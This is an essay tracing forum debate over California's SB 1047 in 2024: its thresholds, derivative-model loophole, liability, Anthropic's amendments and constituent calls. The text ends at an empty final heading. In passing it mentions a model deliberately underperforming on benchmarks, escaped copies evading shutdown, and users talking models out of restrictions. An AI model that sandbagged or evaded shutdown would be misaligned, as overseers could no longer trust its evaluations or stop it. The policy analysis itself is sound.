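# How LessWrong and the EA Forum discussed California's SB 1047 in 2024

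## What SB 1047 proposed and how forum writers first read it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required companies training the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

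LessWrong and the EA Forum both hosted long arguments about SB 1047 in 2024. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a discussion site about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. The EA Forum is for discussing effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Writers often post the same text on both sites, and they speak only for themselves.

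### The bill and its path through the legislature

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored the bill. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that back it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), listed three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. A coalition of trade associations and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill.

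Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, dates the bill's introduction to 7 February 2024 and the first Senate vote to 21 May. That vote was 32 to 1, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records 48 ayes and 16 noes, although *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gives 49 to 15. The Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 votes to 9, according to Bustamante; the *Comments* page of the bill tracker LegiScan gives 29 to 9, probably an early tally. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). The bill had changed in several respects by then. For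 instance, the marked-up digest at CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) shows the perjury penalty and a planned state office struck out. Forum writers in the spring were reading the earlier, stricter text.

That text turned on the term *covered model*. In the version of 20 March, which the Judiciary Committee summarised, a covered model was one whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the steps of arithmetic in which engineers count computing), or one likely to perform about as well on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. A covered model had a *hazardous capability* if people could use it to bring about certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. There were four kinds of harm:

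- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal in a human;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

These were the bill's *critical harms*.

Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a *positive safety determination* by reasonably ruling out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology and was exempt from most other duties. Otherwise, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down fully, and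 write a *safety and security protocol* describing its tests and precautions. It also had to follow *covered guidance*, which included federal and state standards and industry best practice. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained despite these measures, the developer could not start training.

After training, the developer would test the model's capabilities and could try again to make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model only with reasonable safeguards, and not at all while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The Attorney General could sue for up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. *Derivative models*, which are modified versions of existing models, were exempt from the determination. Forum writers later had considerable difficulty with this exemption.

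### The February dispute

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long posts on AI for his newsletter and LessWrong, went through the bill section by section in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. He already wanted regulation of frontier models but disliked California acting as if it were the federal government. He worried mostly that the bill would do too little.

The easiest route to a positive safety determination was to show that a planned model would score below an existing one on the relevant benchmarks. Mowshowitz saw four ways for this to fail. A developer might hold its model's scores down on purpose, or the model might score lower only because the existing model's developer had gamed the tests. A model that understood its situation might choose to underperform. The developer's pre-training forecast of the scores might be wrong. And the benchmarks might not measure anything relevant to danger.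 He liked that the bill required a decision before training, but he also thought that if a model is worth training, nobody can really know in advance whether it is safe.

He had a different objection to the shutdown duty. A "full shutdown" covered only copies in the developer's possession or control, so copies that had escaped or that others had downloaded would keep running, even though those are the ones people would most want to stop. He was startled that a developer who could not rule out hazardous capabilities was still allowed to release the model with "reasonable safeguards". He thought the fines were limited and doubted that the law was strong enough to make developers comply, writing, "If you want to ignore this law, you probably can." He still viewed the bill favourably, as a good-faith effort that placed little burden on anyone away from the frontier. He thought it was net helpful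 against ordinary catastrophes and could later be strengthened against existential ones.

Dean Ball, a state-policy analyst at Stanford's Hoover Institution writing in a personal capacity, concluded from the same text that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". His argument, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional as *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, is stronger than that claim suggests.

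The argument starts with the bill's scope. Supporters defended the 10^26 threshold as one that only very rich companies could reach. But the definition also covered any model of similar performance, whatever its training cost, and progress in open-source AI consists largely of matching last year's best model with far fewer resources. Ball pointed to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, which small open models were by then matching almost weekly with a fraction of its parameters. If the same thing happened to the models of 2024, the law would come to cover startups that had never spent as much as the largest companies.

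Developers of covered models would have to meet a standard that Ball thought nobody could honestly satisfy. He had GPT-4, a closed model with extensive safety testing, write a password-reset email for a supposed IT director at a wastewater plant. The request looks innocent, but the result is a phishing lure. Whether the lure leads to a disaster depends on how well the plant has secured its systems, which the model's developer cannot know. Yet the developer would have to rule out that outcome before training, when it can forecast benchmark scores but not every particular ability. The standard would be even harder to meet for an open model, since users can strip out its safety features and the release rules would require the developer to prevent people from making derivatives that cause critical harm. Ball observed that Apple could not promise that an unbuilt MacBook would never be used in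 a crime. In an April email, which Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024), he wrote that it is very hard to guarantee that a general-purpose tool will have no nefarious uses.

Mowshowitz answered Ball's essay in the second half of his own post. He wrote that at most three existing models, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude, came near the bill's definition, and that none of them was open. He thought Mistral and Meta, neither of them a small startup, might have to worry later. He also noted that derivative models, which include most open models, were exempt from the duties. He thought Ball had invented a rule that a product must never do harm, when the bill's standard concerned mass casualties and half a billion dollars of damage.

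Mowshowitz and Ball were partly talking about different years when they disagreed about the bill's scope. Mowshowitz was right about the models of February 2024, while Ball was describing a trend. Whose view was correct depended on whether "similar performance" meant similar to the best models at any given time or to the best models of 2024. Mowshowitz took it to mean the current state of the art, so the threshold would rise as models improved. The spring amendments instead set a fixed threshold, the performance expected from 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and under a fixed threshold Ball's prediction about startups looks sound. By May, Mowshowitz accepted that smaller models might bring many more companies under the law by 2027.

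A model covered by the law was still far from banned. A startup behind the frontier could claim a determination by pointing to a stronger model that already had one. That would not work if the stronger model could not get one either, and Ball and Mowshowitz disagreed about whether anyone should release such a model openly.

Mowshowitz and Ball also each misread part of the bill. Mowshowitz wrote that "no one is saying you cannot train, unless I am missing something", but a clause Ball had quoted told developers to refrain from training where an unreasonable risk remained. Ball claimed that a developer who turned out to be wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. That felony would be perjury, which means lying. Under the March text, developers who made a good-faith error stayed in compliance if they reported it within 30 days and stopped operating the model until they met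 the other duties.

Under Mowshowitz's post on LessWrong, commenters argued over how the law should classify AI models. One called the release rule unprecedented, since chainsaw makers do not have to show that buyers won't commit the obvious crimes. Another replied that selling bazookas is illegal for exactly that reason, so someone has to determine whether each model is more like a chainsaw or a bazooka, and the bill offered a way to do that. The first commenter then asked about knowledge that anyone can get from a California public library, such as how to make a nerve agent. The second pointed to the bill's definition of hazardous capability, which excludes harms that would be about as easy to cause without the model.

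The first commenter then made a better argument, that a user can break a forbidden project into innocent-looking pieces, for example by asking for explosives to compress a lead sphere "for an art project". To stop this, a developer would need a model that tracks each user and reasons about the purpose behind a series of requests, and such a model might lose out to less scrupulous competitors. The commenter added that open models, which nobody supervises after release, would become illegal at a fairly modest level of ability. The second commenter accepted that result for models that made the listed harms much easier, arguing that tort law is based on holding people responsible for harm they could reasonably foresee. The first replied that courts do not usually hold a manufacturer liable once the user has modified the product, and the two did not reach agreement. The definition answers the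 library objection, but it does not help a developer detect a plot split across several requests.

### The May text, step by step

By the beginning of May opposition had become loud, partly on the strength of a disputed claim that legislators were fast-tracking the bill. Mowshowitz responded on 2 May with a very long set of questions and answers. Later that month Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, published "Thoughts on SB-1047" on both forums, after what he put at about four hours of work. Amendments had by then replaced the positive safety determination with a *limited duty exemption*, which did much the same job. Both men laid the bill out as a series of decisions for a developer, and their versions agree closely:

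1. Is the new model a derivative of someone else's? If so, the developer has no duties, and responsibility stays with whoever made the original.
2. Will its training take more than 10^26 FLOP, or will it match what that much computing would have bought in 2024? If neither, the bill does not apply.
3. Will it be weaker, on all the relevant benchmarks and in general ability, than a model that already has an exemption, or than an uncovered model that plainly lacks hazardous capabilities? Then the developer can claim an exemption before training starts.
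4. Otherwise the developer secures the model, prepares a shutdown, follows the covered guidance, writes a protocol that includes its tests, and trains.
5. It runs the tests. If they turn up no hazardous capability, it can claim the exemption now.
6. If they do turn one up, it must keep its safeguards in place, take precautions before any wide release, re-examine its protocol regularly, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Or it can decide not to release.

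Greenblatt expected perhaps three organisations to go through the whole sequence at any one time, with everybody else leaving at step 3. He also expected the first models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to be harmless in the bill's sense, so covered models would normally be exempt. A developer could therefore publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, contrary to what many opponents believed. In practice, the bill ruled out publishing the weights of a model with hazardous capabilities. Greenblatt thought this was a reasonable tradeoff because nobody can take published weights back, though he did not think the question was clear-cut.

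Jessica Taylor, one of the critics Mowshowitz answered, doubted that steps 4 to 6 were possible. A developer had to give "reasonable assurance" that its protocol would work, and she argued that no one could do so in good faith, because users can reliably talk any model out of its restrictions. She thought the state might as well drop the bill or ban such training. Mowshowitz replied that reasonable assurance is an auditor's term for high but not absolute confidence. He said a developer should assume that users will defeat the restrictions and test what the model can do without them. On that basis, he thought he could give reasonable assurance for every model then public, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. He conceded that this might become impossible for more capable models, and said that developers should then change what they do. Taylor was reading the statute as written, while Mowshowitz was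 reading it as he expected courts to apply it. The same difference had accounted for much of his disagreement with Ball.

### The derivative-model loophole

Step 1 had a loophole, because the May text didn't limit how much further training a developer could do and still call the result a derivative. Suppose a company takes a model that was trained with 10^26 FLOP and trains it with another 10^27. The company has done nearly all of the training, and the finished model may be far more dangerous than the original. On a literal reading, the model is still a derivative, so the company has no duties under the bill, and the original developer may be held responsible for a system it never saw.

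Mowshowitz and Greenblatt both proposed a limit of 25 percent of the original model's compute. If the original used 10^26 FLOP, the new model would stop being a derivative after another 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP. The company in the example would reach that point 2.5 percent of the way through its planned run and would then take on the duties itself. Mowshowitz added an absolute ceiling of 10^26 additional FLOP, which would apply whenever the original had used more than 4 x 10^26. Greenblatt added a spending limit, also 25 percent, to cover developers who spend heavily on better data but little on computing. He guessed that courts would reject the ten-times trick anyway, but wanted the text fixed.

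A limit of this kind leaves the original developer responsible for cheap modifications, and some critics thought even that unfair. Nick Moran compared it to forbidding the sale of blank books because a buyer might write something dangerous in one. A model might know no chemistry until a stranger trains it on weapons manuals. Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because nearly all the effort of producing a dangerous book goes into writing it, while in Moran's example most of the effort goes into the model and the stranger adds only a small last step. He held that if a trivial amount of extra training makes a model dangerous, the developer has released something dangerous. Charles Foster raised a harder case, in which a third party combines one company's safe model with another company's unsafe one, and the first company is plainly not at fault.

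### Other repairs, and what support depended on

Foster's case bears on Mowshowitz's second main amendment, which concerned the comparison in the definition of hazardous capability. The bill compared the harm with what people could do without any covered model, so an ordinary assistant that made everyone more productive, including criminals, might seem to have made a harm easier. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, noted that cybercriminals did about $12.5 billion of damage in 2023. If 5 percent of them used the best open model, he argued, it would be involved in about $625 million of harm, which is over the bill's $500 million threshold, even if it hadn't increased the total. Mowshowitz answered that the threshold applied to attacks on critical infrastructure and to autonomous crime, and did not simply add up ordinary fraud. He still wanted the bill to use what people could do with other covered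 models already known to be safe as the comparison, and to confirm that the harm must be acute and concentrated. His smaller suggestions included indexing the $500 million to inflation and waiving fees for small firms.

Greenblatt would have deleted the similar-performance clause that Ball and Mowshowitz disagreed about. He argued that a 10^26 FLOP threshold alone is simpler and that benchmarks are easy to game. Computing power per dollar also grows more slowly and predictably than algorithmic efficiency, so covered models would remain expensive. He acknowledged that a future model of 10^25 FLOP might be dangerous and not be covered. He also leaned towards a higher bar for hazardous capability, because the harms that worried him most were on the scale of 100 million deaths or an AI takeover. His draft definition, which he called half-baked, would have counted a model as hazardous if there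 was more than a 10 percent chance that it could, for example, double the speed of competent hacking teams or of AI research, or let a team of fewer than 20 moderately able people kill over a million.

Greenblatt thought the bill would be "pretty good" if the derivative definition was fixed and enforcement was sensible, but he listed conditions that would change his mind if they didn't hold. The first was that AI posed a substantial risk of catastrophe without costly countermeasures. The second was that at least one of four other claims was true: serious misalignment was a real possibility, powerful AI would favour attackers over defenders, it might bring explosive and dangerous economic growth, or leaving it unregulated would strengthen the adversaries of liberal democracies. The third was that the bill would not put Western developers at a large disadvantage beyond the cost of safeguards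 that were necessary anyway. People who reject the claim about catastrophe have little reason to want the bill, however well drafted, and Mowshowitz had noticed that many of its opponents did reject it.

Greenblatt's remaining condition was that the law be administered so that a developer who competently tested a harmless model could easily claim the limited duty exemption. He wrote that he would oppose the bill if challenges to exemptions succeeded even for models as plainly safe as GPT-4. Legislators later removed the exemption, and Greenblatt commented on his post that compliance would now cost notably more without, as far as he could tell, making anyone safer. A developer could still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but a developer behind the frontier could no longer settle the question before training. Greenblatt became less sure that the bill was good but still thought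 it was probably net positive.

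## Anthropic's letter and the amendments of summer 2024

### A price threshold and the end of the exemption

By mid-June 2024 the bill had a new definition of a covered model, which ended the February argument over "similar performance". To be covered, a model now had to take more than 10^26 FLOP to train and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed in its analysis of 18 June that only the legislature could lower the dollar figure. The price threshold also addressed Ball's worry about startups, since a cheap model would stay outside the law however capable it was. The committee warned that if the price of 10^26 FLOP fell below $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous, the legislature might have to act again.

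The new text also narrowed the derivative-model loophole by making anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3 x 10^25 FLOP or more responsible for the result. This threshold was close to the 25 percent limits that Mowshowitz and Greenblatt had proposed. The committee doubted that the original developer could vouch for every model fine-tuned with less compute than that. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By those figures, someone can alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much data as it was trained on. To address this, the committee let the Frontier Model Division revise the computing thresholds from 2027.

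The same committee amendments removed the limited duty exemption, so even the developer of a harmless covered model would have to write a full protocol and certify compliance every year. Greenblatt criticised this change on 23 July, in a comment under his *Thoughts on SB-1047* (2024), as adding cost without adding safety. His criticism depends on developers being able to tell reliably when a model is harmless. Someone who distrusts their judgement would value the extra paperwork more.

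### Anthropic's terms

On the day of Greenblatt's comment, Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, sent a seven-page "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if the legislature made all the changes it requested. It made no commitment to support a bill with only some of them.

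Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that large developers should have a safety and security protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. The company already had such a plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and had found the burden reasonable. It blamed much of the opposition to the bill on provisions outside the core.

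In its letter, Anthropic mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to act against a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions work, and that an agency that had never built a frontier model might well require the wrong ones. Anthropic's own leaders had spent months drafting its scaling policy, and the first product launch under the policy still revealed many ambiguities.

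Anthropic proposed penalizing developers for catastrophes that actually happened instead. A developer would decide what went into its protocol and publish it. The state could step in before a catastrophe only if the company failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe did happen and a defect in the protocol had materially contributed, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic accepted that courts should not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it, but argued that a developer can in principle train a model not to help. This reasoning was close to the chainsaw-and-bazooka argument made under Mowshowitz's February post, and on that question Anthropic sided with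 the bill's defenders.

The Frontier Model Division would have little left to do under this scheme, so Anthropic asked the legislature to drop it.

### RobertM's reply on LessWrong

The LessWrong user RobertM went through the requests one by one. RobertM would gladly have cut the section requiring developers and owners of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and guessed that it was "pork" for Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors. The section also seemed to require anyone with a big enough cluster to sell access to it. RobertM wanted to fix a clause that could be read as forbidding developers to use a model before testing it, since most tests involve using the model. The whistleblower duties for contractors seemed too burdensome for what they achieved. RobertM thought removing the perjury clause was mostly a matter of public relations, because it was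 standard but had frightened people, though the bill would still need some way to make companies follow their published plans.

On other points RobertM was undecided or opposed. The bill required cloud providers to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, which Anthropic thought duplicated federal rules. RobertM was willing to drop this requirement unless the federal rules rested on an executive order that the next president could repeal. Anthropic also wanted to loosen the requirement that companies describe their tests precisely enough for outsiders to repeat them. RobertM doubted that a company could reliably carry out a procedure if writing it down would take a lot of extra work.

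Anthropic's request to narrow the whistleblower protections drew a sharper response. Anthropic wanted to protect only employees who reported false statements or breaches of the protocol, and worried that broader wording would lead to leaks of intellectual property. RobertM sympathised about leaks, but pointed out that the narrower version would remove protection from an employee with reasonable cause to think a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Somebody in a large company will eventually raise a false alarm, and RobertM suggested reducing the damage that false alarms do. A commenter added that the risk of a company going ahead despite its own staff's fears was far greater.

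The disagreement over pre-harm enforcement mattered most. RobertM thought that removing it would take away the bill's main way of preventing a catastrophe, and also the main way the state might impose pointless costs. RobertM partly misread the bill, however, as letting the Attorney General sue a company over a grossly inadequate testing plan and seek remedies up to shutdown and deletion of the model. The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) let a court order shutdown or deletion only for a model that had already done harm or posed an imminent risk. For a bad plan alone, the main sanction was a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training.

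RobertM also asked who would judge the quality of a protocol after a disaster. Courts are harder for an industry to capture than a small agency, but they almost certainly have no AI experts. RobertM's broader complaint was that Anthropic's requests did not look like those of a company mainly worried about existential risk. Early lawsuits, repeatable tests and broad whistleblower protection are all burdensome, and they make the most sense for preventing an irreversible disaster. RobertM was unsure whether the existing bill was good or bad overall, and thought Anthropic's version would have a smaller effect either way. Without much enthusiasm, RobertM would "probably take the gamble" on the Division.

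### What liability can deter

One commenter under RobertM's post explained why the threat of damages may be too weak. A developer worth $5 billion, with all of that money available, could pay for $1 billion of damage caused by its model, and would have good reason to avoid the accident. If the damage were $400 billion, which the commenter put at about 1 percent of the stock market's value, the developer would lose everything and most of the damages would go unpaid.

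Suppose a safety measure would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. For the $1 billion catastrophe, the measure prevents $10 million of expected damage and saves the developer $10 million in expected payments, so the developer's interest matches the public's. For the $400 billion catastrophe, it prevents $4 billion of expected damage but saves the developer only $50 million, because the developer can lose at most $5 billion. A company that considered only its own liability would spend no more than $50 million on the measure.

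The commenter's solution was also pre-harm enforcement, penalising the risk itself as regulators fine nuclear plants for unsafe practices that have not led to an accident. Anthropic's approach could work if several billion-dollar accidents came months or years before an enormous one, because developers would have time to learn. It would fail if AI went from causing no catastrophes to causing one that no company could pay for.

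Another commenter replied that compulsory insurance for a very large sum might close the gap, because a developer would pay for risk in advance through its premiums. The commenter said this would work only if insurers priced the risk accurately, with lower premiums for practices that really reduce it, and if some catastrophes were small enough for the insurer to survive. The second condition is the weak point. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too, so insurance would let liability deter larger harms, but still only up to a limit.

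A third commenter objected to the timing. They argued that if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental tasks people can, was two or three years away, governments needed to start building expertise immediately. An agency founded three years later, they said, would need another two or three to become competent.

### The August amendments

Wiener announced a large set of amendments on 15 August. He credited Anthropic with some of them and said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", though not everything the company wanted (TechRepublic, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*). The table compares the July text with Anthropic's requests and the result.

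| | Text of 3 July | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-harm enforcement | Fines for any violation, with or without harm; shutdown or deletion orders only after harm or at imminent risk | Only for failing to write, publish or follow a protocol, for materially false statements about it, or at imminent catastrophic risk | Fines on developers for unsafe practices only after harm or at imminent risk; injunctions possible earlier |
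| State office | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No Division; the Government Operations Agency could raise the covered-model threshold | No Division; the agency issues guidance and binding rules for auditors, under a nine-member board |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Quality of the protocol as a factor in judging "reasonable care" after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as one factor |
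| Perjury | Yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury | No perjury or other criminal penalties | Yearly statement of compliance, with no new criminal penalty |
| Fine-tuner becomes responsible at | 3 x 10^25 FLOP, whatever the cost | $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | 3 x 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million |

The state kept some power to act before harm occurred. The August text tied fines to harm, but it also removed the express limit on injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant an injunction only against conduct that threatens irreparable injury. The Attorney General would therefore have a stronger remedy than before, but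 one that was harder to obtain.

The two $10 million figures in the table set different thresholds. Every covered model costs over $100 million, so 10 percent of its cost is always more than $10 million, and Anthropic's threshold would have risen with the model's cost. Someone who spent $20 million fine-tuning a billion-dollar model would have stayed below Anthropic's threshold of $100 million, and the original developer would have remained responsible. Under the final text, the fine-tuner becomes responsible at $10 million, provided the work also passes the FLOP threshold.

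Some of the August changes bear on disputes from the spring. "Reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, replaced the phrase that Jessica Taylor had thought no honest developer could satisfy. It means the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. The amendments also limited critical harms to those that a developer had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin said a developer would not be responsible for a dangerous modification if the culprit could have built the same thing just as easily from scratch. This limit helps the blameless company in Charles Foster's example and partly addresses Nick Moran's complaint about blank books.

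Some amendments made the bill stricter. They moved the start of yearly outside audits from 2028 to 2026 and made the rules for auditors binding. The deadline for reporting a safety incident stayed at 72 hours, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days.

### The "Guide to SB 1047"

On 20 August Mowshowitz posted *Guide to SB 1047*, another section-by-section reading. He concluded that the bill was "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". By then he saw it mainly as a transparency law. Developers of the most expensive models would have to publish their safety plans, test results and assessments of the remaining risk, so that outsiders could find faults and competitors could copy good ideas. He thought this visibility was what the public and the government most lacked.

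He expected the costs to be small. A thinly traded prediction market he had set up gave an 81 percent chance that a developer could get an audit for under $500,000, which is 0.5 percent of the cost of the cheapest covered training run. He also warned that if a catastrophe came first, legislators would hurriedly pass something much harsher.

Much of the post answers objections. Critics called the bill redundant, since the common law already makes negligent companies pay for the harm they cause, but also said that it would cripple the industry. Mowshowitz replied that companies could still legally carry out plans that involved reasonable care, and that any other plan already exposed them to ruinous lawsuits. This reply is strong against the claim that the duty of care would destroy open models. It is weaker on the audits, reports and published protocols, which are new duties even for a careful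 company, and he admitted that the audits might cost something that safety alone would not require.

He acknowledged that the amendments had weakened the bill. He found it "rather scary" to hold back serious fines until after a disaster, because by then the model might be loose on the internet, the company might be unable to pay, or everyone might be dead. The state would also have no dedicated body to build up expertise, and "reasonable" care might not mean much if the whole industry was reckless. He would have preferred a stronger bill, but believed the amendments had reduced the bill's costs more than its benefits.

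One commenter on LessWrong thought he was too trusting, and imagined Newsom seeing an AI-generated image on X, deciding that it threatened democracy, and calling the Attorney General to have Grok, the model built into X, shut down. Others pointed out that the bill defined critical harm in terms of weapons, mass casualties and $500 million of damage. The commenter answered that the definition also included "other grave harms to public safety and security", and that politically friendly judges could stretch those words. Anthropic had asked in July for the removal of a "vague catch-all", apparently this one, but it was still in the bill.

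A defender of the bill offered to bet that the courts would apply the law as written. The commenter offered a different bet, that the new board would issue guidance on "best practices" covering topics such as misinformation and deceptive imagery, and that developers would censor their models in response. The defender called this a much weaker claim, since non-binding guidance differs from a judge holding a company liable. The commenter noted that nobody had taken the bet.

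The defender made the stronger argument about courts, because the catch-all covers only harms "of comparable severity" to the listed ones, and a misleading picture is far less severe than mass casualties. The point about guidance is harder to dismiss. Developers had to "consider" official guidance, and Mowshowitz himself read this as making guidance one factor in what is reasonable. A cautious company might therefore follow guidance even though it was not required to. Still, the guidance was supposed to concern critical harms, so a board that issued guidance on misinformation would have exceeded its authority.

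Another commenter worried that releasing a model might be illegal if it could write an effective computer virus and users could bypass its restrictions with prompts, even if the model did more good than harm. The commenter wanted to exempt anything that a human expert could already do. The August text had moved in the opposite direction, exempting only information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably find elsewhere, and most ordinary people can't write viruses.

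### Anthropic's second letter

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote again, this time to Newsom, in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and its own proposal. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain and did not ask Newsom to sign. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that auditors working under binding state rules might bring back some of the rigidity it had objected to in July.

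LessWrong users discussed the letter in Zach Stein-Perlman's shortform, a page for notes too brief to be full posts. One commenter was "really happy" with the letter, saying that Anthropic had stated its views on AI risk clearly and that its fear of overeager enforcement seemed fair. This commenter still supported the bill, and suspected that a conflict of interest partly explained why Anthropic did not. Another commenter objected that Anthropic had written only about catastrophic misuse, and hoped that this did not reflect its real priorities. The first commenter conceded the point but still thought the letter was much better than Anthropic's earlier statements, and better than OpenAI's letter on the bill.

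The criticism was accurate. In August Anthropic warned that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, perhaps within one to three years, but did not mention misalignment, the danger that an AI system will pursue aims its developers never intended. A month earlier Anthropic had mentioned both large-scale misuse and AI systems that "act autonomously in destructive ways".

Another commenter could not see how a company that expected catastrophic risks within three years could object to early enforcement and to a state office with the expertise to understand those risks. Someone suggested two possible explanations but was not sure that either was right. Anthropic might expect to develop dangerous capabilities itself and contain them, while smaller companies lagged well behind. Or it might think the threat so serious that only the Defense Department, the FBI and the intelligence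 agencies could deal with it, in which case a small office in Sacramento would add little.

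## Appeals to legislators and forecasts of Newsom's decision

### Calls to the Assembly

While Anthropic was pressing for amendments, some forum users tried to get Californians to speak up for the bill. On 12 August 2024, the campaigners Elmore and De Simone (2024) posted *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047!*, which asked residents to spend five minutes contacting their legislators. Three days later, Buffy Wicks's Appropriations Committee would decide whether the bill went to the full Assembly.

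An EA Forum commenter who had worked in political offices thought the calls would matter because most people don't care enough about an issue to contact a representative, which makes a large number of messages about one bill significant. The commenter told people to use the official contact forms, where they could give an address to prove that they were constituents. The commenter expected many forum users to have a representative on the committee, since Wicks represented Berkeley and another member, Matt Haney, represented San Francisco.

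The calls were short. The LessWrong user kave rang Wicks's office and explained, with some hesitation, that kave lived in the district but couldn't vote. The person who answered offered to record the call as support and said goodbye. Another resident who couldn't vote had put off calling, fearing that the office would ignore anyone who admitted this, but kave's experience suggests that the fear was exaggerated. One LessWrong user posted a letter they had written to an assemblymember, in which they relied on the experts who had endorsed the bill and wrote almost nothing about its provisions.

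If offices only keep a tally, a detailed opinion is wasted on them. One commenter accepted this but wondered what would happen if 300 people called to ask the committee to keep the same clause. If that would have worked, the commenter wrote, people worried about existential risk had failed by not agreeing beforehand on what to protect. This was a good criticism, because a caller who simply says "support" gives legislators no reason to avoid weakening the bill, and the amendments of 15 August then weakened it. But agreement would have been hard to reach, since RobertM had been only lukewarm about keeping the Division and Greenblatt's main complaint concerned an exemption that legislators had already removed.

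### The suspense file and the word "dishonest"

The appeal on LessWrong originally claimed that misinformation and lobbying by big technology companies had "stalled" the bill in the Appropriations Committee. The user cfoster0 called this "extremely misleading". Any bill that would cost the state more than $150,000 goes into the committee's *suspense file*, where it waits until after the state has prepared its budget. The committee then announces which bills will move forward. SB 1047 was one of many bills in the file, and it would have been there even if nobody had lobbied against it.

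Elmore and De Simone changed the sentence to say that the bill risked "getting watered down or failing to advance" because of lobbying and misinformation. The bill was watered down within days, though some of the changes came from Anthropic, which had argued for them openly.

A commenter complained that readers had upvoted the correction far more than the appeal itself, and suspected them of using it as an excuse to look down on activism and do nothing. Someone else guessed that the upvotes came from a dislike of dishonesty. One of the organisers objected to that word, writing that the mistake could fairly be called sloppy but could not have been manipulative, because it had worked against their own goal of getting people to call at the right moment. The organiser also maintained that lobbying did threaten the bill in committee and that phone calls could counteract it, whereas no number of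 calls would make the bill cheap enough to avoid the suspense file.

The critic replied that the mistake went in a predictable direction. People can deceive themselves, and they tend to check a claim less carefully when it suits them. The critic thought it reasonable to use "dishonest" for errors that systematically favour one political side, even if nobody decided to lie. Another commenter preferred "misleading", because most people hear "dishonest" as an accusation of deliberate deceit. The critic argued that people mostly say "dishonest" when someone tells different things to different audiences, and that it matters little whether some part of the speaker's mind notices the contradiction. The other commenter conceded that it might matter little to someone trying to predict the speaker's behaviour, but said that people think a deliberate lie is worse and react differently when accused of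 one.

The organiser's defence is only partly convincing. "Stalled" did hide the most useful fact, that a decision was coming on a known date, but the false explanation also gave people someone to blame, which helps to recruit callers. The critic defines dishonesty as a systematic pattern, but the thread contained only one error, which the organisers had corrected. Calling the organisers dishonest, even by that definition, would require evidence of several mistakes that usually favoured the bill.

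### Letters to the governor

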